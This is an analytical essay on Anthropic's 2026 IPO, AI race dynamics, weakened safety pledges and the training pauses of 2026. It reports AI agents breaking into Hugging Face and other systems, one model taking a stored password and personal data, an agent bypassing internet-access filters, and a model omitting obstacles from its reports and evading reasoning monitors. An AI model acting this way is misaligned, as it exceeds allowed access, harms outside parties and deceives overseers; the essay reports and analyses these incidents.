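Anthropic's income is much less certain than its bills. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay for Claude by usage. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months, and many customers can stop spending at any time. To meet its computing contracts, Anthropic has to keep selling a great deal of AI, but it doesn't have to train a larger model, since it could use the same chips to serve customers or do safety research.

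*Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributes its customers' usage, and therefore its revenue, to new models. The company describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. It released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress.

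The third quarter may show what happens when customers prefer a rival's models. Published figures imply that Anthropic's revenue rose by about 140% between the first and second quarters, then by 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz blames part of the slowdown on unpopular Claude models and on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But Astra came out in September, so it can explain only the last few weeks of the quarter, and others blamed the summer. OpenAI told investors that its growth had accelerated after Astra, according to a source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Companies seeking investment have an incentive to say that, but it fits the pattern that Anthropic describes.

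### Using Claude to build its successors

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan for recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI models builds a more capable one. He says Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had written that the industry should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

Anthropic also warns investors that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, and could inherit faults that are hard to detect, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) adds that Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly does its safety research. If Claude were misaligned, it could undermine the work meant to reveal the fault.

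Amodei's essay and the prospectus are compatible if Anthropic wants a limit on every company and intends to compete until one exists. Models of the race predict that developers will compete in this way even if they would all prefer to go slower. But this means Anthropic's investors are paying for something its chief executive thinks may be reckless. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

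### When safety costs sales

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that stronger safeguards can delay new models and weaken its competitive position. The company adds that it might have to withdraw or retrain a model after release "at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33.2 billion in revenue. The company continues to earn money from these customers while it investigates them, so catching them sooner would make its models safer to sell but reduce its income, at least at first. The estimate includes breaches of commercial terms as well as misuse, so only part of this revenue comes from anything dangerous.

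Amodei has long argued that safety also attracts customers. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (December 2025) summarised his view that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. Anthropic's prospectus is more cautious. Wang and Soni found that the company expects the market to reward reliable and secure systems but calls the returns on its safety spending unclear.

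Prospectuses list almost everything that could go wrong, partly because investors can sue over omitted risks, so Anthropic's warnings don't mean it expects safety to ruin its sales. Its payment dates and its dependence on new models are better evidence of pressure to keep up.

### What founder control can and cannot resist

Ordinary shareholders at Anthropic can't vote out directors who sacrifice profit for safety, as they normally could at other companies. The seven founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes, although they own only about 10% of the company. Another share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have experience in areas such as AI safety and public policy, elect four of the seven directors. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies bought $26 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale at the time of the listing.

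Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty helps them defend an expensive delay if shareholders sue. The public can't use it to force a delay, because Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of this status. There was little sign of that on the first day of trading. Anthropic had set the price at $83, above its original range, and the shares closed at about $97. Investors already knew that the company had postponed training a model by more than a month to protect it against theft, and they evidently didn't regard a delay of that length as a disaster.

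The trust is weaker than its four board seats suggest. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule it if Anthropic's employees support them. He thinks its members look better suited to corporate governance than to judging the dangers of AI. According to the L.A. Times column, it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders were no longer devoted to safety and tried to use the trust's board majority. The founders' control ends about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three.

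These arrangements protect the founders' judgement from investors, whether that judgement favours caution or speed. If the founders decide that Anthropic must lead in order to make AI safe, others in the company can do little about it. The special shares don't protect Anthropic from customers who leave or suppliers who expect payment. Anthropic may also come to depend on lenders, who, like customers and suppliers, would have no votes but could refuse to lend. Amodei said on the day of the listing that he hoped the company would borrow in future, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

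### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can try to resist these pressures by making a promise. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but Anthropic has since weakened the policy more than once.

The first change to attract much criticism concerned the policy's risk levels. Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level, including the tests that would give early warning of it, before reaching the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level-three safeguards without having published the detailed warning tests for level four. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company also pointed out that its new policy did set capability thresholds for level four. That answered part of the complaint, but it also confirmed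 that Anthropic could replace a promise before keeping it became inconvenient.

The change in February 2026 was more important, because Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It now promises to hold back a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* quotes this wording from Axios. Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

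The new promise applies least when rivals are close, as US companies usually are, so Anthropic will often be free to carry on. Similarly, in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of the race, the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic also decides for itself whether a lead is significant. Under the new policy, it can go ahead without breaking a promise. Its defenders can say that the old promise was never credible, because the company would have broken it rather than fall far behind, but the breach would have been public and Anthropic would have had to explain it.

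Ten months earlier, in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI had said that it might adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. The reasoning is that withholding a dangerous ability protects few people when it is already available elsewhere.

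The objection is that the least careful developer can then lower everybody's standards. OpenAI's conditions limit this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Anthropic had put a similar exception in a footnote to its policy in October 2024. This complicates the argument for a race to the top, because rivals can copy an exception as easily as a safeguard.

OpenAI's exception is narrower than Anthropic's in one respect. Suppose two companies are level, and each has a dangerous model that it can't yet make safe. Under OpenAI's rule, neither could relax its safeguards, because neither has released anything, whereas Anthropic's rule wouldn't commit either company to waiting, because neither has a lead.

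Both companies say that no single developer can solve the problem alone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development, while OpenAI wanted democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", to set the rules. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic was willing to admit evaluators on its own but would slow down only with the rest of the industry. A month later, Anthropic postponed training its next model without waiting for other developers. It will therefore sometimes do more than it has committed to in writing, but nobody can rely on it to take precautions it hasn't promised.

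In October 2026, Calvin criticised this gap between Anthropic's statements and its conduct. Besides the February policy, he listed its very large computing deals, its spending on automated AI research and a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. He also criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress and that would have overridden parts of state AI law.

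Amodei replied with a list of choices that had hurt Anthropic, including strict filters on biology questions, a delay to its Mythos model, support for controls on chip exports and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz agrees that the harm was substantial, but thinks that other legitimate considerations had forced the company to make several of these choices. Amodei's list suggests that Anthropic will accept losses for safety, though Calvin's suggests that it will stop short of losing its place at the frontier.

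### Recruits and resignations

Competition for staff ought to be the strongest mechanism in the race to the top, because few people can do alignment work and they can choose where to do it. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic the same month. John Schulman followed in August, saying he wanted to focus on alignment. If Amodei is right, losing them should have pushed OpenAI to compete for alignment researchers. It first responded by dissolving the team Leike had led and spreading the remaining members around the company. A single case proves little, but it shows that departures can weaken safety work at a company before they lead to any improvement.

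Anthropic also had a prominent resignation in early September 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon left and warned that AI could kill all humans. He gave up unvested equity by leaving, which makes it unlikely that he was exaggerating for money.

Hubinger, who had worked on the deception experiments, also puts the chance that AI will kill humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Wang and Soni. He was still at Anthropic when they reported this, although Coxon, who had similar fears, had resigned. Resignations like Coxon's alert the public but leave the company with fewer people inclined to object. That matters more at Anthropic than elsewhere because its employees have a role in overruling the trust.

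Those employees now have a lot of money at stake. The stock-market listing made thousands of current and former staff millionaires on paper. The founders' combined holdings were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost them about $15 billion. Most existing shareholders couldn't sell for up to 180 days, and the founders couldn't sell for up to a year, but other employees could sell up to a tenth of their shares immediately.

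Anthropic announced its November delay eleven days after the listing, when almost everyone in the company still held shares they couldn't sell. The founders were evidently willing to risk some of their own wealth for a six-week delay, though a year's delay would test that willingness much more.

### The argument from China

Amodei says that the race to the top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. But he makes roughly that argument about China, writing that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first. He gives this as one reason why stopping development would be infeasible and undesirable.

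Competition with China may be a reason for American companies not to slow down together for long, but it isn't a reason for Anthropic to keep up with OpenAI. If Anthropic fell six weeks behind OpenAI, the American lead over China would stay the same. Even if the leading American company lost six weeks, that would use up only a small part of the lead, which Amodei puts at six to twelve months at most.

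A longer slowdown would be harder to reconcile with Amodei's aims. In his September essay, he says that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but that is longer than the lead he describes. American companies could take that much time without falling behind only if China slowed down too, or if restrictions on advanced chips widened the gap. Amodei proposes both, but Anthropic controls neither.

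Moving fast can also help China if Chinese developers steal the results. A stolen model would give them in a day what took an American company months to develop. The postponement Anthropic disclosed in October was meant to protect its technology from theft. Someone who wants American companies to move fast to stay ahead of China should sometimes want the leading company to wait until it can keep its models secure.

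### The Pentagon's penalty

The American government has also shown that it can punish a company for its position on safety. Anthropic worked willingly with the military. It introduced a version of Claude for national security customers in June 2025 and won a Department of Defense contract a month later. According to Fudan University, this made Claude the first frontier model authorised for the US government's classified networks. But Anthropic insisted that the government not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

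The US government wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The defence department, by then called the Department of War, designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

The courts have disagreed about the penalty. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that the company warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, because customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

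The government's ban did no visible harm to Anthropic's total sales. The figures in its filings imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when the dispute broke out, and $11.5 billion in the second. Sales might have grown even faster without the ban, but the government clearly couldn't cripple the company by refusing to buy from it. Anthropic's founders had also shown that they would give up an important customer on principle.

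The dispute was about how a customer could use Claude, and Anthropic could refuse without slowing its research. A long delay in training, by contrast, would put all of its income at risk, and a government determined to stay ahead of China might object even more strongly than it did to limits on surveillance and weapons.

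## What the delays of 2026 did to the pace of AI

Anthropic and OpenAI each held back some of their own work several times in 2026, without a promise from any rival to do the same. The effect depends on which stage the company holds back. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Reinforcement learning comes next, and then the company tests the model, uses it internally and eventually sells it. A company that postpones the sale can still use the new model itself, but a company that postpones pretraining has no new model to use.

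| Delay | What stopped | How long | Company's reason | What continued | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | General release | February to June | Too dangerous for the public | Limited access, and sales of other models | METR tested an early version in March |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September | Outside reports on the attack |
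| Anthropic, summer | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the reinforcement learning | Failures during tests | Fable 5.1 launched on 1 September | None on the pauses |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it had better safeguards | An agent got around limits on internet access | Sales of existing models | None on the pause |
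| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release planned for October | For good, though GPT-6.2 Astra launched on 17 November | It didn't reliably keep within the limits of its tasks | Sales of the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol | The missing release |
| Anthropic, next model | Start of pretraining | At least six weeks, November to January | Protection against theft, and better alignment | Sales and new releases | A disclosure in its prospectus |
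| Anthropic, 14-day wait | Use of each new frontier model in capability research | 14 days a model | A first step towards a speed limit on self-improvement | Safety and security research | None so far |

### Why the companies stopped

Most of these delays followed something going wrong. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part. OpenAI then paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that its largest planned run had stayed on hold until 28 August.

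On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the training pause that followed to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. A few days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

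Anthropic's models had also got into real systems during tests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes sessions of 10 to 34 hours in which a testing partner's mistake left models connected to the internet when they should have been isolated. One early model, working on an impossible task, found a stored password, gained control of an outside system and obtained someone's personal data. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had deliberately tried to escape human oversight.

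Almost any developer would stop and investigate after its software broke into another organisation, so these pauses are weak evidence that a safety mission slows a company down. The Mythos hold and the postponement of pretraining are better evidence, because no accident forced Anthropic into either.

### What customers waited for

Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing on X in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. In June, Claude Fable 5 beat the previous public record on Epoch's index by only about three weeks of progress, which gives his claim some support. If Mythos was already about as capable in February, Anthropic was four or five months ahead then and lost most of its lead while it waited.

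The hold delayed public access to such a model, but not the creation of the world's best model, because Mythos already existed. It probably added less than four months to the public's wait, since Anthropic would have spent part of that time on ordinary testing.

OpenAI's customers lost less when the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The release was due in October and the replacement arrived on 17 November, so they waited two and a half to seven weeks longer. The replacement scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra and cost 20% less, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

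The safety report that OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 Astra gives little sign that the extra weeks made the product safer overall. Mowshowitz goes through the report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI found that people could talk it out of its safeguards more easily, and had to adjust which risky requests it refuses. The company compared GPT-6.2 Astra with the model already on sale, so it may still have fixed the fault that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

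GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model that OpenAI has released at the "High" level of its scale for AI self-improvement. OpenAI was selling it seven weeks after withholding another model, and considers it more useful than that model for building successors.

Both companies now routinely restrict some models. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, after the model found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. Anthropic is holding some newer models back from general release until its misuse classifiers improve. Like the Mythos hold, these restrictions limit who can use a model but don't stop the company from learning from it.

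### Six weeks in index points and hours

Suppose a company's progress stopped completely for *w* weeks and then resumed at the old rate. At 15 index points a year, the company would be 15*w*/52 points below its original path. A time horizon that doubles every four months, or about 17.4 weeks, would be shorter by a factor of 2^(*w*/17.4).

| Length of delay | Index points lost | Time horizon shorter by a factor of |
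|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.6 | 1.08 |
| Six weeks | 1.7 | 1.27 |
| Four months | 5.0 | 2.0 |

A six-week delay leaves a company with a model whose horizon is a little under 16 hours instead of 20.

This is probably an overestimate for the November postponement. Anthropic put off only pretraining, and it can use the same chips to improve its existing models through reinforcement learning. If more chips arrive in the meantime, the January run may also finish faster than a November run would have. However, Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved staff to safety projects from pretraining, reinforcement learning and the teams that run the models. If they don't go back in January, Anthropic's capability research could stay slower for longer than six weeks.

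The 14-day wait works differently. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for two weeks in research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz reports that Amodei calls this a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement. The wait costs less than 14 days of progress, because researchers carry on with the previous model. If the new model would let them work *k* times as fast, they could have done those two weeks' work in 14/*k* days, so they lose

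14 × (1 − 1/*k*) days

The wait delays research by 2.3 days if the new model makes research 20% faster, and by seven days if it doubles the speed. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled, but that increase built up over several models and many months. One new model probably adds much less, so each wait probably sets Anthropic back a few days.

A two-week wait would matter more if AI models could do nearly all the research. A company that needed only two weeks to build each generation, and couldn't start the next without the latest model, would then take four weeks per generation, which would halve its pace. Anthropic has adopted a rule that slows it little now but would slow it most in the situation that Amodei fears. It is unclear whether Anthropic would keep to the rule then, since the wait would also lose it much more of its lead.

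### Who was ahead in November

A leading AI company acting alone can delay the world's best model only by the length of its lead over rivals, so the effect of Anthropic's postponement depends on how far ahead the company was.

In mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points. GPT-6.2 Astra had about 62, Gemini 4 Neon 61 and Gemini 4 Carbon 60. OpenAI gained five points in the eleven weeks between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and at that rate it would need about six and a half weeks to make up three points. Anthropic's lead was therefore roughly as long as its delay. If the companies' next models came in the same order and with the same gaps between them, the delay would make the world's best model about six weeks late and leave Anthropic level with OpenAI.

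The order may well change. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index in early September. Claude Opus 5.5 led by the end of that month, Gemini 4 Carbon took over in the autumn, and Fable 5.2 passed it on 9 November. These are also finished models, whereas Anthropic postponed one that it hadn't begun to train. If OpenAI or Google started pretraining a comparable model in October, that model could be the first of its generation whatever Anthropic did. Neither company publishes its training schedule, so outsiders can't tell whether the postponement will delay the best model by six weeks or not at all.

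OpenAI's own problems make a longer delay possible. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) thinks that safety problems in the autumn delayed OpenAI by about as much time as Anthropic has given up. If that's right, the two companies were both delayed without agreeing to it, and the effect on the pace of AI depends on how far ahead of Google they both were. In November the gap between Fable 5.2 and Neon was four points, or under nine weeks at the same rate. If the delay lasted longer than that, Google would have the best model unless it slowed down too.

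### How rivals responded

Google showed no sign of slowing down. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and released Neon, its fourth Gemini 4 model, on 18 November. Neon was only slightly more capable than Carbon. It scored one point higher, but it cost about 17% less per task and took 21 minutes instead of 36, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* describes it as a fast model that performs just below larger, slower ones. Some of the rush to release models was therefore competition on price and speed, which doesn't by itself bring AGI closer.

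Google's Argon appeared five days after OpenAI announced its September pause, and Neon appeared about three weeks after Anthropic disclosed its delay to investors. Those gaps are too short for Google to have been taking advantage of its rivals' pauses. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports from the prospectus that training a frontier model can take weeks or months. Testing takes more time after that, so Google must have begun most of this work before it knew that either rival would stop. If it decided to speed up or take more care in response, the effects will appear in its 2027 models.

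OpenAI responded on the day Amodei's essay appeared. Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay that proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence and asked other developers to join them in putting human control first. Tech Trenches objects that they gave no numerical threshold, timetable or means of enforcement. Smaller competitors carried on as usual, and Meta, Thinking Machines Lab and Baidu all released cheaper models in November.

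Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict that rivals will slow down when one company convincingly commits to slowing down. The events of 2026 haven't tested this prediction, because Anthropic's postponement wasn't a binding commitment.

### The index before and after

The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a rate of 15 a year. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in early September, though Epoch has also published a figure of 167. The record therefore rose by another 3.5 to 4.5 points in just under three months, or 15 to 19 a year, during a summer when both companies paused some of their training. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that two newer models, Fable 5.2 and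 GPT-6.2 Astra, took the top two places in November.

So the index shows no slowdown, but the pauses may still have had an effect. Given the error in Fable 5's score alone, the rate over the summer could have been anything from about one point a year to more than 30.

A bigger problem is that the November delay could not yet have changed any test scores. Before they paused anything, companies had already trained much of what they released in the autumn. The model that Anthropic postponed won't begin pretraining until January, and it will need months of further work before anyone outside the company can test it.

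Epoch has also changed how it calculates the index. It now uses a Bayesian model, which combines the test results with starting assumptions to give each score a range of plausible values. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that this gives better-justified estimates of the uncertainty. The change is an improvement, but comparisons of models from before and after the delays need to use scores that Epoch calculated in the same way. The Artificial Analysis index has a similar problem, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 53 in early September and about 57 in November.

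A lasting slowdown would show up eventually. If the frontier's pace fell from 15 points a year to 10, the record would be 2.5 points below the old trend after six months, which is still within the error on a single model. After a year it would be five points below, and several companies' models would show the same gap. A single six-week delay would never put the record more than 1.7 points below the trend.

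### Customers, revenue and the share price

Anthropic warned investors that delays could hurt its business, but there is little evidence of actual losses. While the company was holding Mythos back, its revenue more than doubled from one quarter to the next. Revenue might have risen faster with Mythos on general sale, but customers clearly weren't leaving in large numbers.

Anthropic's summer pauses probably didn't cause its slower growth in the third quarter, because they affected models that weren't yet on sale. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

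Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* is the most direct report of a commercial cost. It was published in September, after Anthropic and OpenAI had both spoken of slowing down. A start-up that builds its product on Claude has reason to worry if better versions might arrive late. But worried customers don't always leave, and those who distrusted both companies' plans would have had to switch to Google or a smaller developer. Figures showing how many customers moved their spending, and when, would be much better evidence.

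Anthropic's share price rose by about 7% on 30 November, the day Amodei's essay appeared, but the rise is not good evidence that investors approved of the delay. MSCI, which compiles widely used stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, and funds that track them had to buy the shares. Investors also already knew about the delay, which the company had disclosed in October, before its public offering. And the rise was implausibly large for a response to the essay. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, so 7% comes to more than $100 billion, well above a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The rise does make it unlikely that investors saw the essay as a disaster, but the price might have risen further without it.

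### Whether the delay was real

Tech Trenches' complaint that no outsider can check the November date applies to nearly all of these delays. Customers can see that a model isn't on sale, but only the company knows when it would otherwise have trained or released it. The best available evidence for the postponed pretraining is the prospectus, which disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. This is almost certainly the delay that Amodei described in November.

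In the United States, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over an important false statement in its prospectus, usually without having to prove that it meant to deceive them. That makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented a delay outright. But the threat of a lawsuit deters a company much less from exaggerating a delay than from hiding one, because investors sue when the truth comes out and the price falls. If Anthropic had invented a delay, the truth would be that it was further ahead than it had claimed, and its shares would probably rise. Regulators can still punish either kind of false statement.

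The date of the filing is more persuasive. Anthropic disclosed the delay on 26 October, before the planned November start, in a list of risks to investors, so it wasn't seeking credit for the delay at the time. Tech Trenches notes that after the listing the delay was presented as safety leadership. That is a fair criticism of the publicity, but it doesn't make the delay less likely to have happened.

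The prospectus does not include the January date, the six-week minimum or the aim of improving alignment, which Anthropic gave only in Amodei's essay. Its phrase "more than a month" could mean five weeks. Investors could also sue over false statements in the essay, but they would have to show that Amodei had deceived them deliberately or recklessly.

A delay can also be real but barely slow the work. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of their training anyway. If so, the company changed a planned date, but its researchers and chips did much the same work as before. Another commenter replies that an employee would probably expose such a public pretence. This is somewhat persuasive because researchers at the company have resigned in protest, but employees might disagree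 about whether a gap between training runs counts as a pause.

The 14-day wait is even harder to check, because Anthropic has to decide which research counts as capability work. A project to make Claude hallucinate less could be classified either way. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone who will check the 14-day wait or record which research used the new model.

After the summer's pauses, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. He also said companies should use the time to build preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could do some of the checking, though Mowshowitz thinks they haven't received the full employee-like access the company promised. They would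 need a dated copy of the original training plan and a log of how Anthropic used its chips in November and December. Anthropic could show them both records without making them public.

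## Pressure from campaigners, evaluators and lawmakers

Anthropic and OpenAI chose nearly all of their 2026 delays themselves. People outside the companies have tried to slow development by campaigning, testing models and passing laws. In June 2026 the US government blocked public access to Claude Fable 5 for 18 days, which shows that outsiders can take a frontier model out of public use. But that model had already been trained, and nobody outside the industry has yet clearly delayed the training of a frontier model.

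### The pause letter and its successors

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI developer to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No frontier developer agreed. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July.

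Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but the letter probably wasn't the reason. He complained that it lacked technical nuance, and OpenAI had already taken nearly three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4 without being asked to pause.

The letter may have had more effect on governments. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence warning about extinction in May 2023, and Britain announced its AI summit in June. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also alarmed politicians, so the letter was at most part of the cause.

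The institute's statement of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed the statement. It asks less of companies than the 2023 letter did, because a developer can always say that its next model won't be superintelligent. The statement hasn't stopped a model, but legislators have taken up the idea. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the US and Britain. The main American bill was still in committee when The Standard published *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026).

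The support comes from an unusual mix of people. The institute's Pro-Human Assembly in September 2026 listed Bernie Sanders, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, Steve Bannon and the head of the largest US trade union federation as speakers, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026).

### Campaign groups and public opinion

PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international pause on training the most powerful models. More than 300 people marched past AI companies' London offices in February 2026 to demand that chief executives publicly support a pause, and hundreds joined a march organised by PauseAI's British branch in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Amodei and Altman called for slower progress between the two marches. By then their companies' models had broken into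 other organisations' systems, which is a more likely reason for their calls than the February march.

PauseAI achieved one of its better-documented results in August 2025, when 60 British parliamentarians signed its letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a safety pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its tests. The model had been available for months by then, and keeping the pledge would have delayed its release only by the time needed to finish a report.

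ControlAI, based in London, approaches politicians one at a time. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, though Britain still has no such law. The much older Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, worked mainly on technical alignment until its leaders decided that the research was unlikely to succeed in time. It now campaigns for an international halt, and two of its leaders published a bestseller on the subject in 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI aimed to raise $6 million in its fundraiser at the end of that year. Meta alone spent nearly as much, $5.9 million, on lobbying Washington in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

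Public opinion is largely on the campaigners' side. In a survey the Future of Life Institute commissioned in 2025, 64% of US adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. In an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections, cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites exit polling in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote.

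These polls don't show that most voters want a pause in training. Someone might answer yes to the exit-poll questions because they worry about electricity bills or lost jobs, without ever having thought about superintelligence.

Opposition to data centres could slow training more directly than a statement about superintelligence, because companies need buildings and power. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted to restrict data centre development. But a company turned away by one city may build in another, and the models of 2026 ran in data centres that already existed. If local opposition does slow AI, it will do so later, and the opponents will have many different reasons for objecting.

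### What evaluators can hold back

METR and the UK's AI Security Institute test unreleased models only with the companies' permission, and neither can block a release. Evaluators also tend to start testing late, when the company has finished most of a model's training and is preparing to sell it, so their findings can rarely affect when the company trains it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes such a test. In the weeks before launch, the US government, the British institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. Fifty people working full-time would reach 4,000 hours in only two weeks, and adding people doesn't help much with a fault that takes two months to find.

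The time available for testing models before release seems to have fallen since 2023. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving staff and outside testers only days with its newest models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automation saves time on existing tests, but it's less useful for finding dangers nobody expected. It's unclear whether OpenAI was typical, because the main developers don't consistently publish how long they spend on testing.

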